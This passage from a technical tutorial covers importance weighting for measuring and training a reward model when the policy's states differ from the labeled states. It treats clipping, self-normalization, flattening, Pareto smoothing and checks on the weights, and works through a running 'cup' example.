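With a cap of 5, only region C's weight changes. The bias is 0.05 × (12 − 5) × 40% = 14 percentage points, so the estimate averages 13.5% instead of the true 27.5%. More labels don't reduce this bias. The variance falls to 0.52 / n, less than a fifth of its earlier value.

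The size of the bias depends on the losses as well as the weights. If the reward model made no errors in region C, clipping there would cause no bias. The bias is largest when the reward model makes large errors on states that the policy visits often and the expert rarely labeled, which is the problem that weighting is meant to reveal.

### Self-normalization

Self-normalization divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

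R̂ = Σ w_i ℓ_i / Σ w_i

To find its bias and variance, subtract R from both sides:

R̂ − R = [(1/n) Σ w_i (ℓ_i − R)] / [(1/n) Σ w_i]

The numerator averages zero, because E[wℓ] = R and E[w] = 1. The denominator is close to 1 when n is large. Treating it as exactly 1 gives the variance to first order:

Var ≈ E[w²(ℓ − R)²] / n

The denominator varies a little, and it tends to be high in the samples where the numerator is far from zero. This creates a bias of about −E[w²(ℓ − R)] / n. For the cup, that is −0.8 percentage points with 100 labels and −0.08 with 1,000. The bias shrinks as 1/n and the standard error only as 1/√n, so the bias soon becomes negligible.

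With self-normalization, the variance for the cup is about 1.89 / n, a third less than for the plain estimate. If a sample happens to contain too many labels from region C, both the numerator and the denominator rise, and part of the error cancels. But if the reward model made no errors in region C, extra labels there would raise only the denominator, and self-normalization would slightly increase the variance.

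Self-normalization also cancels any constant factor by which the estimated ratio is wrong, because the factor appears in both sums. For example, an engineer who forgot to correct for the set sizes would get weights four times too large. The plain estimate would average 110%, which is impossible for an error rate, but the self-normalized estimate would not change.

Self-normalizing only partly cancels an error confined to one region. If region C's estimated weight is 6 instead of 12, the plain estimate averages 15.5% and the self-normalized one about 22.1%. Dividing by the sum of the weights can also hide a region without labels, as KMM and KLIEP can, so the average weight is worth recording before dividing.

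### The cup with a cap of 5

The root-mean-square error combines bias and variance into one typical error, √(bias² + variance). The table gives it in percentage points, using the first-order variance for the self-normalized estimates. "Both" means clipping the weights and then dividing them by their new sum.

| Estimate | Average estimate | Typical error, 100 labels | Typical error, 1,000 labels |
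|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 8% | 19.7 | 19.5 |
| Plain | 27.5% | 16.9 | 5.3 |
| Clipped at 5 | 13.5% | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| Self-normalized | about 27% | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| Both | 20.8% | 11.7 | 7.4 |

With 100 labels, only about five come from region C, so variance is the main problem and clipping helps. Clipping stops helping at about 120 labels for the plain estimate and 215 for the self-normalized one, and with 1,000 labels it hurts because its bias is the main problem.

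Clipping also lowers region C's share of the total weight from 60% to 38%, which leaves region B with the largest share, at 46%. The estimate from 1,000 labels becomes less accurate, although the rise in ESS from 132 to 260 looks like an improvement.

In reward model training, this shift matters only if it changes which model has the lowest weighted loss. With a cap of 5, weighted training would still select the earlier model that halved its error in region C by doubling its error in region A. But it would not select a model that lowered the error in region C from 40% to 30% and raised the error in region B from 10% to 25%. That model would reduce the average error on the policy's states from 27.5% to 26%, but with the cap, the reduction in region C would count for only 2.5 points and the increase in region B for 4.5.

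### Rescaling the weights during training

Multiplying all the weights by a constant scales the whole training loss, so it doesn't change which reward model is best. Self-normalizing over the full labeled set also multiplies the weights by a constant, so it only affects regularization and step size.

If every weight is four times too large, the penalty on large coefficients is in effect four times too small, and plain gradient descent takes steps four times as long. Optimizers such as Adam mostly cancel the change in step length because they divide each gradient by its recent typical size.

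Normalizing within each small training batch makes the divisor change from batch to batch. A batch of 32 cup labels has a 19% chance of containing none from region C. Dividing by the batch's average weight would then multiply the weights of the other labels by about 2.4. Batches that do contain region C often have more than one of its labels, and each then gets less weight because the batch's total is fixed. Over many batches, region C would get about half of the total weight instead of 60%. Dividing by the average weight over the whole labeled set avoids this.

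### Large true ratios and errors in the estimated ratio

Clipping reduces variance whether a large weight is correct or badly estimated, but its downside is very different in the two cases.

In the cup example, region C's weight of 12 is correct, so capping it at 5 discards information about where the policy goes. Now suppose that all the weights are correct except that a classifier gives one image from region A a weight of 300 because of an unusual reflection, and the reward model is also wrong about that image. With 1,000 labels, the incorrect weight would raise the plain estimate from 27.5% to 57.5% and the self-normalized estimate to 44.2%. Capping weights at 12 and self-normalizing would bring the estimate back to 28.3% without changing any of the correct weights.

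In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri used exact weights to train a simple classifier on points from two overlapping clouds, then tested it on points from a partly different pair of clouds. Capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the classifier worse. They then made the same distinction, expecting capping to be less useful when large weights reflect the true ratio than when they come from uncertain estimates.

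Estimation errors tend to be worst where the weights are largest. Nagumo and Fujisawa (2025), in *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination*, note that ratio estimates often become unstable where either density is small, particularly if the data contain outliers. They address this while fitting the ratio, before there are any weights to clip, by multiplying each point's contribution by a function that falls rapidly toward zero far from the bulk of the data. Outliers then have little influence on the fit, and the method doesn't require the true ratio to have an upper limit.

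An engineer can often tell whether a large weight is correct by refitting the estimator on different episodes. Region C's weight would stay near 12 because it is estimated from 50 labels, while the weight of 300 would probably change a great deal. If the weights are correct, the remedy is to collect more labels in region C; otherwise the estimator needs improving, and a cap can limit the damage until then.

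### Choosing a cap

The usual theoretical starting point is the rule in *Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008), which caps each weight at √n times the average weight, where n is the number of labels. The total weight is n times the average, so no label can then supply more than 1/√n of the original total. That limit is 10% with 100 labels and about 3% with 1,000.

The rule comes from balancing bias against variance. Ionides shows that the variance of the clipped estimate is at most τ · E_dπ[ℓ²] / n, even if the unclipped estimate has infinite variance. Both bias and variance go to zero as n grows if the cap τ also grows, but more slowly than n.

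To find the best rate, he assumes that the density of the weights falls off like z^(−(a+2)) at large values z. A smaller a means that extreme weights are more common. The bias is then proportional to τ^(−a). If a is below 1, the variance without clipping is infinite, and with clipping it is proportional to τ^(1−a) / n. Setting the squared bias equal to the variance gives

τ^(−2a) = τ^(1−a) / n, so τ = n^(1/(1+a))

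At a = 1, the boundary between finite and infinite variance, this cap is √n. Ionides calls it slightly strange that more extreme weights need a higher cap. They need one because a heavier tail contains more of the total loss, so cutting it off causes more bias.

When a is above 1, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n with or without clipping. With a cap of √n, the squared bias still shrinks at least that fast, but with a cap that grows more slowly, it may not. In Ionides's simulations, caps of n^0.25 did poorly in large samples because the bias outweighed the reduction in variance. With 1,000 labels, n^0.25 is 5.6, close to the cap of 5 that worked so badly in the cup example.

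The √n rule works much better there. With 100 labels, it caps the weights at 10 and lowers the self-normalized estimate's typical error from 13.7 to 12.9 points. With 1,000 labels, the cap is about 32, so none of the weights change.

Ionides also proposes choosing the cap from the data. For each candidate τ, the engineer estimates the bias as

b̂(τ) = −(1/n) Σ max(w_i − τ, 0) · ℓ_i

and then estimates the mean squared error as b̂² − Var(b̂) + Var(R̂), with both variances calculated from the sample. Subtracting Var(b̂) corrects for the fact that squaring a noisy estimate makes it too large on average. The engineer keeps the cap with the lowest total. For the plain cup estimate, the true optimum is about 8 with 100 labels and 11.4 with 1,000, though the cap chosen from a particular sample would vary around these values.

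Ionides tested both rules on a simple Gaussian problem and on a model of cholera epidemics. Each had a mean squared error close to that of the best fixed cap. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) develops another data-driven cap, with guarantees for finite samples. But any data-driven cap has trouble when the weights are very uneven, because the sample may contain too few large weights to show how much loss the cap removes. Ionides makes a similar point and suggests looking for a better source of samples if the clipped and unclipped estimates differ a lot. For a reward model, that means labeling states closer to those the policy visits.

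In practice, the following steps are a reasonable default:

1. Correct any obvious fault in the estimator before clipping.
2. Set the cap at √n times the average weight.
3. Use the same clipped weights in the numerator and the denominator.
4. Report the share of the total weight that the cap removed, for each region if possible. A cap of 5 removes 35% of the total for the cup, all of it from region C.

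If the weights are for training, the engineer can also compare caps by the held-out error of the resulting reward models. This comparison should weight the held-out labels by the unclipped ratios, because otherwise a low cap would look good just by giving difficult states less weight. Kimura and Hino describe this method, importance-weighted cross-validation, and show that it is almost unbiased with exact weights. They also cite experiments in which various weighted estimates were consistently too low.

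### Flattening

Flattening raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. A power of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and a power of 0 makes them all equal. Kimura and Hino trace this method to Shimodaira's 2000 paper on covariate shift, which proposed it because training with the full weights can be unstable.

Unlike clipping, flattening changes small weights as well as large ones. With λ = 0.5, region C's weight falls from 12 to 3.5, and region A's rises from 0.14 to 0.38. Flattening keeps the weights in order, so states with different ratios never end up with the same weight. It also shrinks estimation errors. With the same λ, a weight that was 4 times too large becomes only 2 times too large.

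There is no fixed upper limit on a flattened weight, but there is a limit on the variance. For λ ≤ 0.5, Jensen's inequality gives

E[w^(2λ)] ≤ (E[w])^(2λ) = 1

The average squared weight is therefore at most 1, however extreme the original weights were. If the loss is also bounded, the weighted loss has finite variance.

Flattened weights describe a different target. Multiplying the labeled density by w^λ gives a distribution proportional to

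p_L(s)^(1−λ) · d_π(s)^λ

Flattening the weights by raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1 makes the weighted labels represent a distribution between the labeled states and the policy's states. In the 40-dimensional Gaussian example, this distribution is a Gaussian whose mean is λ times the policy's mean, and the ESS as a share of the labels is exp(−10λ²). With λ = 0.5, the expected ESS rises from 0.005% to 8% of the labels, but the weighted labels represent states only halfway to the policy's, like the middle waymark in telescoping estimation. If the reward model's errors are concentrated near the policy's states, the higher ESS doesn't help detect them.

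### Relative ratios

The relative ratio compares the policy's density with a mixture of both densities:

w_α(s) = d_π(s) / [α d_π(s) + (1 − α) p_L(s)] = w(s) / [α w(s) + 1 − α]

The relative density ratio cannot exceed 1/α, because its denominator is always at least α d_π(s). Kimura and Hino credit Yamada and colleagues (2013) with using it as a training weight.

A classifier gives one such ratio almost directly. If the policy's states make up a share α of the pooled states, then w_α(s) = c(s) / α, where c(s) is the classifier's probability that s came from the policy. This avoids the odds, which are sensitive to small changes in c when c is near 1. For the cup, α would be 0.8, and changing c from 0.96 to 0.98 would raise the weight from 1.20 to 1.225 instead of doubling it. However, no weight could exceed 1.25, and region C would get only about 10% of the total weight. The engineer can lower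 α by putting fewer policy states in the pool.

Xu and colleagues compared estimators using a relative ratio with α = 0.5. They prefer this version when estimating with neural networks because the mixture has positive density wherever either distribution does. The relative ratio can be converted back to the ordinary one with w = w_α / (2 − w_α), but the instability then returns, since raising the relative ratio from 1.85 to 1.90 raises the ordinary ratio from about 12 to 19.

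The table compares the methods on the cup. All the estimates use self-normalization, and the last two columns give the typical error in percentage points.

| Weights | w_A | w_B | w_C | Region C's share | ESS of 1,000 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.14 | 1.20 | 12 | 60% | 132 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.14 | 1.20 | 5 | 38% | 260 | 11.7 | 7.4 |
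| Flattened, λ = 0.75 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 6.4 | 42% | 244 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.10 | 3.5 | 24% | 506 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Relative, α = 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.18 | 5.7 | 41% | 238 | 11.7 | 6.7 |

When the three methods are set to give region C about 40% of the weight, they have nearly the same error. How strongly an engineer adjusts the weights matters more here than which method they use.

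Drawing a share α of the labeled states from the policy's own visits would remove the relative ratio's bias. The labeled distribution would then be exactly the mixture in the ratio's denominator, so the relative ratio, which never exceeds 1/α, would be the correct density ratio. If 10 of 100 labeled states come from the policy's visits and the weights are computed for the pooled labels, the self-normalized estimate has a typical error of about 9.6 points, less than in any row of the table for 100 labels. With 100 of 1,000 labels from the policy's visits, the typical error is 3.0 points instead of 4.3.

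### Pareto smoothing

Clipping gives all the largest weights the same value, even when some should be larger than others. Pareto smoothing instead replaces the largest weights with a series of values that follow a fitted curve. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) use the generalized Pareto distribution, which statisticians use to describe the upper tails of many other distributions. It has a starting point u, a scale σ and a shape k. A larger k makes extreme values more common, and the variance is infinite once k reaches 0.5.

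The method has four steps:

1. Take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of 0.2n and 3√n, rounded down. With 1,000 labels, M is 94.
2. Set u to the largest weight outside this group, and fit σ and k to the M weights above it.
3. Replace the M weights, from smallest to largest, by

   u + (σ/k) · [(1 − (z − ½)/M)^(−k) − 1], for z = 1, …, M

4. If any new weight exceeds the largest original one, reduce it to that value.

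Step 3 gives approximately the expected values of M ordered draws from the fitted distribution. Suppose the three largest weights among 1,000 labels are 300, 40 and 38, and the fit gives u = 5, σ = 3 and k = 0.5. The smoothed values are about 81, 46 and 36. The largest weight falls by almost three quarters but remains the largest, and the other two change little.

Vehtari and colleagues prove that the smoothed estimate has finite variance under fairly mild conditions, even when the original estimate does not. They compared it with plain weights and Ionides's cap on exponential distributions, using 1,000 simulations for each setting. Smoothing always had a lower error than the plain weights. It also did at least as well as the cap, except when k was about 0.5 and the sample size was intermediate, where the cap did slightly better. They suggest that the cap was perfectly calibrated for that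 case. This agrees with Ionides's analysis, in which the best cap is n^k, where k is the Pareto shape.

Pareto smoothing doesn't suit the cup example, because the weights take only three values and have no smooth tail to fit. It is better suited to the continuous range of weights that a classifier gives to images. The Python library ArviZ includes the method.

### What learning theory says about truncated weights

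The calculations so far apply to one fixed reward model. During training, an algorithm compares many possible models, and some may look good only because they happen to fit a few heavily weighted labels. Cortes and colleagues bound this effect. For a finite set of H candidate models and a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies

R ≤ R̂ + 2M(log H + log(1/δ)) / (3n) + √[2 E[w²] (log H + log(1/δ)) / n]

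Here R̂ is the plain weighted error and M is the largest weight. The last term is usually the largest, and it depends on n / E[w²], which is the ESS for a large sample.

With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the true error of a single model of the cup could be up to 23.7 percentage points above the weighted estimate. With 1,000 labels from the policy's own states, the margin is 7.9 points. For 1,000 candidate models, the weighted margin grows to about 47 points. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are much smaller.

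If the weights have no upper limit but E[w²] is finite, Cortes and colleagues still obtain a guarantee, but its margin shrinks as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). They also extend the guarantee to any substitute weights u, with a margin that has one term for the bias, |E[(w − u)ℓ]|, and another that grows with the average squared substitute weight. Clipping, flattening and relative ratios all accept some bias to reduce the second term.

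They chose to sort the labels by weight, divide them into groups and give each label its group's average weight. The weights are all equal with one group and unchanged with one label per group. Unlike clipping, this keeps the total weight the same. In their experiment, they chose the number of groups by cross-validation, and the classifier needed fewer training points than with the exact weights.

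*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) shows that kernel ridge regression is nearly optimal without weights if the density ratio never exceeds a known limit B. Apart from logarithmic factors, no other method can guarantee a faster decrease in error as the number of labels grows. Kernel ridge regression fits a flexible function built from kernels and penalizes functions that vary too sharply. The engineer needs to know only B, which determines the strength of the penalty. A larger B calls for a weaker penalty, because smoothing that does little harm on the labeled states can do much more harm on the target states.

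If the ratio has no upper limit but its average square is finite, Ma and colleagues return to weighting and prove that kernel ridge regression with suitably truncated weights is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, in this larger class of problems. Truncated weights can therefore achieve the best possible rate as long as the cap suits the sample size, as Ionides also found for simple averages.

Both results assume that the kernel method can represent the true relationship between states and labels. Kimura and Hino cite later work showing that weighting is still necessary when even a flexible model can't represent that relationship. Neither case exactly matches a neural network trained on images, so the theory is only a limited guide to whether to weight such a reward model.

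### Caps in language-model training software

Software for training language models often caps ratios by default or as an option. These ratios correct for differences between the model that generated a response and the model being trained. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) documents the options in verl, a library for reinforcement learning with language models. Typical caps are 1.5 to 5 for the ratio of a single token and 2 to 10 for the ratio of a whole response. After clipping, verl can also divide the ratios by their average within each batch.

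Capping the ratio for a whole response affects long responses much more than short ones. In Li's example, every token has a ratio of 1.1, so the product is about 2.6 for a response of 10 tokens and nearly 14,000 for one of 100. One alternative in verl is to decide which responses to keep using the geometric mean of their token ratios, which is 1.1 in both cases.

Verl can also drop responses above the cap instead of clipping their weights. Li recommends this when the responses with the highest ratios are likely to be garbage. Dropping them would be a poor choice for the cup, because a cap of 5 would remove every label from region C. The self-normalized estimate of the reward model's error would then average 8.75%, less than a third of the true figure.

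## Checking the weights before using them

Clipping limits the harm a wrong weight can do, but it doesn't show which weights are wrong. Several checks can help identify them. The quickest take seconds and use only the weights, while the most demanding requires new labels from the expert.

### The average weight

Exact density ratios average 1 over the labeled distribution, so the engineer can start by averaging the weights of held-out labeled states. The average won't be exactly 1, because it varies by chance.

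With the exact cup weights, the average falls between about 0.84 and 1.16 in 95% of samples of 1,000 labels, and between roughly 0.5 and 1.5 in 95% of samples of 100. An average of 4 would suggest that the engineer forgot to correct for the set sizes, and an average of 0.4 would suggest that a region has no labels. If region C's weight were 6 instead of 12, the average would be 0.7, which is a clear warning with 1,000 labels but not with 100.

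The average can also be 1 when the weights are wrong. KMM and KLIEP normally force it close to 1 on the states used for fitting. Particle physicists, who use classifiers to estimate similar ratios, often rescale them to average 1, as in *Neural simulation-based inference of the Higgs trilinear self-coupling via off-shell Higgs production* (2025). Rescaling corrects a constant factor, but it would also hide a missing region.

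### How much weight a few labels carry

The effective sample size (ESS) and the share of the total weight held by the top 1% of labels show how much the result depends on a few states. For the cup, the top 10 of 1,000 labels hold 12% of the weight. In the 40-dimensional Gaussian example, the top 10 would typically hold about two thirds.

An ESS can look acceptable despite this dependence. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, a study of patients tested for respiratory viruses, reweighted the cases in which doctors had measured a blood marker to represent all cases. For the marker CK-MB, the ESS was 30% of 4,608 cases and the largest weight was 36. Weighting raised the estimated rate of positive results from 8.01% to 11.06%, but capping the weights at their 1st and 99th percentiles lowered it to 8.61%. About 80% of the increase therefore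 depended on the most extreme weights. For another marker, BNP, 626 cases had an estimated chance of measurement below 1%, and doctors measured the marker in only three of them.

You can't tell from either number whether the weights are correct. An estimator that finds no difference between the two sets gives every label a weight of 1 and gets a perfect ESS.

### The Pareto tail shape

The shape k from the curve used in Pareto smoothing is a useful warning sign even if the engineer doesn't smooth the weights. Vehtari and colleagues consider an estimate based on S samples reliable if

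k < min(1 − 1/log₁₀ S, 0.7)

The threshold is 0.5 for 100 labels, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 above about 2,200. If k is above the threshold but below 0.7, more labels may help. Between 0.7 and 1, the bias is large, and at 1 or above, the largest weights look like draws from a distribution with no finite average. The ESS is too high when k exceeds the threshold, according to *Diagnostics for Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)*, part of the documentation for the R package loo.

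The diagnostic can detect trouble even when the exact weights have finite variance. With 1,000 labels, k would typically be about 0.55 in the 10-dimensional Gaussian example, which passes, and above 1 in the 40-dimensional one. The diagnostic is uninformative in the cup example, where the weights take only three values. Like the ESS, it can't detect weights that are moderate but wrong.

### Balance on features that matter

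The next checks compare the weighted labeled states with the policy's states. For each feature known to matter, such as the cup's distance from the edge, the engineer subtracts the policy's average from the weighted labeled average and divides by the pooled standard deviation. The result is the standardized mean difference. Medical researchers commonly accept an absolute value below 0.1, and *Comparative effectiveness of ertapenem versus other empirical antibiotics in elderly patients* uses the same threshold.

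For the feature "the cup is on the shelf's edge," the difference is 1.45 without weights. It is about 0.35 if region C's weight is 6, and close to 0 if the weight is 12.

The 0.1 rule is strict when the ESS is low. Even with correct weights, the difference for a feature unrelated to the shift has a standard deviation of about 1/√ESS. This is 0.09 for the cup, so roughly a quarter of such features would fail by chance.

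Two distributions can also have the same average and still differ. If half the labeled cups are at the edge and half are 10 centimeters from it, they have the same average distance as cups that are all 5 centimeters away. R-universe's *Assessing Balance* describes a check for this, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which would be 0.5 here.

The most informative features for a balance test are often ones the estimator didn't use. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024), from a particle physics experiment, applies the test to a quantity calculated from the physics of the collision that was not an input to the networks. An engineer could use readings from a distance sensor that the ratio estimator didn't have. But balance tests can only find problems in the features someone checks.

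### A fresh classifier

Training a new classifier to tell the policy's states from the labeled states can reveal differences nobody listed. The engineer uses the weights in both the training loss and the held-out score. If the weights are correct, the classifier's held-out AUROC should be close to 0.5.

A score of 0.5 could also mean that the classifier is too weak. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* recommends training another classifier without the weights. If it can separate the sets and the weighted one can't, the weights are probably the reason. In a five-dimensional example, this test detected both a poorly trained ratio estimator and a poorly calibrated one. The ATLAS paper suggests that the new classifier can be larger than the networks that estimated the ratio.

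The table shows what the cheap checks and a fresh classifier would find for the cup if the classifier's input were the region.

| Weights | Average weight | ESS of 1,000 labels | Top 1%'s share of weight | Fresh classifier's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 132 | 12% | 0.50 |
| No correction for set sizes | 4 | 132 | 12% | 0.50 |
| Region C's weight halved | 0.7 | 225 | 9% | 0.59 |
| Same weight for B and C | 1 | 368 | 3% | 0.75 |
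| Weights based only on the lamp | 1 | 20 | 50% | 0.87 |
| Every weight 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.87 |

Halving the most important weight raises the AUROC only to 0.59, so even small differences from 0.5 matter. At an ESS of 132, chance alone would move the AUROC by about 0.025.

If the original estimator gave B and C the same weight because its inputs didn't show the distance to the edge, a fresh classifier with the same inputs would miss the problem too. A fresh classifier given full images may score near 1 because of the lighting. If the engineer deliberately left the lighting out of the weights, the test should leave it out too.

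### Histograms of the log ratio

The engineer can plot histograms of log w for held-out labeled states and held-out policy states on the same axis. With exact ratios, the policy's bar at any value of w should be w times as tall as the labeled one. For the cup, the bars at w = 12 are 60% for policy states and 5% for labeled states.

In the 10-dimensional Gaussian example, the two histograms are centered at −1.25 and 1.25 with a standard deviation of 1.6, so they overlap well. In 40 dimensions, the centers are −5 and 5 and the standard deviation is 3.2. The plot also gives a useful number, the share of the policy's states with a higher ratio than any labeled state. With 1,000 labels, this share is about 5% in 10 dimensions and almost half in 40.

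If the histograms don't overlap at all, reweighting these labels won't help, because the labeled set has nothing resembling the policy's states. If the plot used full images, the engineer should first repeat it with only the features that matter, since a difference in lighting alone could separate the sets. Overlap is weaker evidence that the sets are similar, because a poor estimator can make very different sets look alike.

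### Refitting the estimator

The engineer can test the whole set of weights by refitting the estimator on different episodes with a new random seed, then comparing the weights for the same labeled states. Region C's weight should vary by about 14%. If it varies by a factor of three, the estimator itself is adding instability.

The ATLAS researchers trained 500 networks for each ensemble on resampled data and averaged their outputs. A wide spread among the outputs for one collision showed that the training data were too limited in that region. Training the paper's networks took about 4,000 GPU hours, but five or ten refits are usually enough to find an unstable weight.

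Refits can agree with each other and still be wrong. In Antipov and colleagues' 40-dimensional test, the classifier missed nearly the whole difference, yet its standard error over three training runs rounded to zero. Changing the seed would not have revealed the problem, but comparing the classifier with any of the other methods would have. Refitting with a different kind of estimator, such as KLIEP on a few hand-chosen features, is therefore worthwhile.

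### Looking at the heaviest states

The labeled states with the largest weights are worth inspecting because classifier-based weights are often least accurate for these states, as *Reweighting with Boosted Decision Trees* (2016) notes. Inspecting 50 images takes only a few minutes.

Warning signs include a shared lamp or recording date, near-copies of a single moment, and states that look nothing like those the policy visits. The expert should also recheck these labels, because one wrong label in region C changes the weighted error by 1.2 percentage points, as much as 84 wrong labels in region A.

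### Importance-weighted validation

Importance-weighted validation tests the reward model as well as the weights. The engineer trains the reward model on four of five folds and multiplies its loss on each held-out state by that state's weight, then repeats this for each fold and averages the results. The importance-weighting identity applies to the held-out states because the model did not train on them.

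The weakness of this check is that it uses the same weights it is supposed to test. For example, the earlier alternative reward model, which made fewer errors in region C but more in region B, was slightly better on the policy's states. But if region C's weight is 6, the alternative's validation error is 17% and the original's is 15.5%, so the engineer would keep the worse model.

Even with exact weights, small validation sets can give misleading estimates. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) shows that the weighted estimate can have a skewed distribution. With 50 cup labels, there is a 36% chance that none is a region C state on which the reward model errs. In that case, the estimate averages only about 3.5%. Each such error in the sample adds 24 percentage points.

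*Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reduces the variance with a control variate, a quantity correlated with the estimate and with a known average. The weights can serve as the control variate because they should average 1. The engineer subtracts β(w̄ − 1) from the estimate, where w̄ is the sample's average weight, and chooses β to minimize the variance. For the cup, the best β is about 0.4, and the standard error with 1,000 labels falls from 5.3 to 4.2 points, about the same as with self-normalization.

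Results on real data suggest that weighted validation helps only a little. In one set of five image tasks from Zellinger's experiments, average accuracy was 50.2% without adaptation to the new images. Choosing a model by weighted validation raised it to 51.2–51.5%, depending on the ratio estimator. The best available model reached 56.0%, but identifying it requires labels from the new images.

### A small audit

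In an audit, the engineer draws states at random from the policy's visits and asks the expert to label them. The reward model's error on these states directly estimates its error across all the policy's visits, without a density ratio. This estimate remains valid even if the old labels follow a different standard.

With m fresh labels, the variance of the estimated error R is R(1 − R)/m. For the self-normalized estimate from old labels, Vehtari and colleagues recommend

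V ≈ Σ w̃_i² (ℓ_i − R̂)²

where w̃_i is each weight divided by the sum of the weights. Setting the two variances equal gives m = R(1 − R)/V. For 1,000 old labels of the cup, V is about 0.00189, so

m = 0.275 × 0.725 / 0.00189 ≈ 106

So about 106 fresh labels measure the reward model's error as precisely as all 1,000 old ones, with a standard error of 4.3 points in both cases. The calculation assumes independent states, so the fresh labels should come from about 106 different episodes.

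Even 30 labels can expose a serious problem. If the error rate on the policy's states were 8%, the ordinary test's estimate, the chance of finding six or more errors would be only 3%. At the true rate of 27.5%, it is 87%.

An audit is a less sensitive test of the weights. With 106 fresh labels, the difference between the audit and the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 6 points. Halving region C's weight lowers the self-normalized estimate by about 5 points, so an audit could easily miss it.

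Reweighting alone makes sense when nobody can label the policy's states and the weights pass the other checks. Buying labels is better when the histograms barely overlap, when k stays above its threshold after the engineer improves the estimator, or when the expert's standard may have changed. It is also better when the engineer only wants to measure the error and can afford more than m labels.

In intermediate cases like the cup, both the audit and the weighted estimate are worth doing. If they agree, averaging them lowers the standard error from 4.3 to about 3.1 points. The engineer can then set aside some audit labels to test the new reward model, add the rest to the training set, and estimate the weights again for the pooled labels.

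## Training a reward model with the weights, and what has come of it

Even correct weights may hardly change the trained reward model. They matter most when the model can't fit every region of the state space at once, and large neural networks often can.

### When weights change the fitted model

In the cup example, suppose that 20% of the states in region B and 80% of those in region C are successes. A very simple reward model that predicts the chance of success might give both regions the same score. Training moves that score to the average success rate of the labels in the two regions. Without weights, this average is (0.25 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%) / 0.30 = 30%. With the exact weights, it is (0.30 × 20% + 0.60 × 80%) / 0.90 = 60%. More labels would make both figures more precise but would not reduce the difference between them.

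A reward model that can score the regions separately would learn 20% and 80% with any positive weights. With unlimited data, weights matter only if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters is right everywhere. Researchers usually credit this point to Shimodaira's 2000 paper on covariate shift. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a linear model fitted to points from a curved function. The model can't avoid errors, and the weights influence where it makes them.

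If the model is correctly specified, weighting usually only reduces precision. Suppose success were equally likely in all three regions and the model gave every state the same score. Without weights, that score would be an average of 1,000 labels. Weighting would reduce the effective sample size to 132 without correcting any bias.

### Why the effect fades in large networks

Byrd and Lipton tested whether weights still matter for networks that can fit all their training labels. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 small photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings, ranging from 256 times as much weight on cats as on dogs to 256 times as much on dogs as on cats, and trained with nine random starts for each.

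Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random start. The 82% is slightly inflated because each weighted model's prediction was a majority vote of nine runs.

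The same thing happened when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognize sentences with the same meaning. But with the most extreme weights, the predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, while engineers normally train BERT for three or four. Flipping 5% of the image labels didn't restore the effect, because the network could still fit every label, including the wrong ones.

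A calculation with two labels shows why the effect fades. Place a success with a weight of 12 at x = 1 and a failure with a weight of 0.143 at x = −1. The model's logit is ax + b, and the weighted loss, in its simplest exponential form, is

12 · exp(−a − b) + 0.143 · exp(−a + b)

For any a, the best b is ½ log(12 / 0.143) ≈ 2.2. The boundary between predicted successes and failures is where the logit is zero, at x = −2.2 / a. When a is 5, the boundary is at −0.44, well toward the failure. When a is 50, it is at −0.04, almost at the midpoint between the two labels. Increasing a always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing it and the boundary approaches the midpoint regardless of the weights.

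*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves a general version for linear models trained by gradient descent. If a linear boundary can separate the labels, training converges to the one with the widest margin, and the importance weights affect only how fast. The remaining distance is at most a constant that depends on the weights, divided by the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1 million, which may be why the effect of the weights takes so long to disappear.

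They prove a similar result for certain neural networks as regularization becomes very weak. If the labels can't be separated, the weights do affect the final linear model, which agrees with the argument from misspecification.

Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes rather than individual states, but the theory covers any positive weights within fixed limits. Reward models that predict numerical scores have the same problem in a simpler form, because a model that matches every label exactly has zero weighted squared error under any weights.

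### What regularization and early stopping restore

L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, preserves some of the weights' effect. In the example with two labels, a penalty that stopped a at 5 would leave the boundary at −0.44. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty made the weights matter even after long training. Batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network, also preserved some of the effect, though they couldn't establish why. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't preserve it, probably because it doesn't stop the parameters from growing.

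The size of the correction then depends on both the density ratio and the L2 penalty or stopping time, and nobody has a principled way to choose either of the latter for this purpose. Xu and colleagues warn that giving the weights more influence may not improve accuracy on the target distribution, because regularization also changes the margins. Their bound on the target error, like the one from Cortes and colleagues, gets looser as the effective sample size falls.

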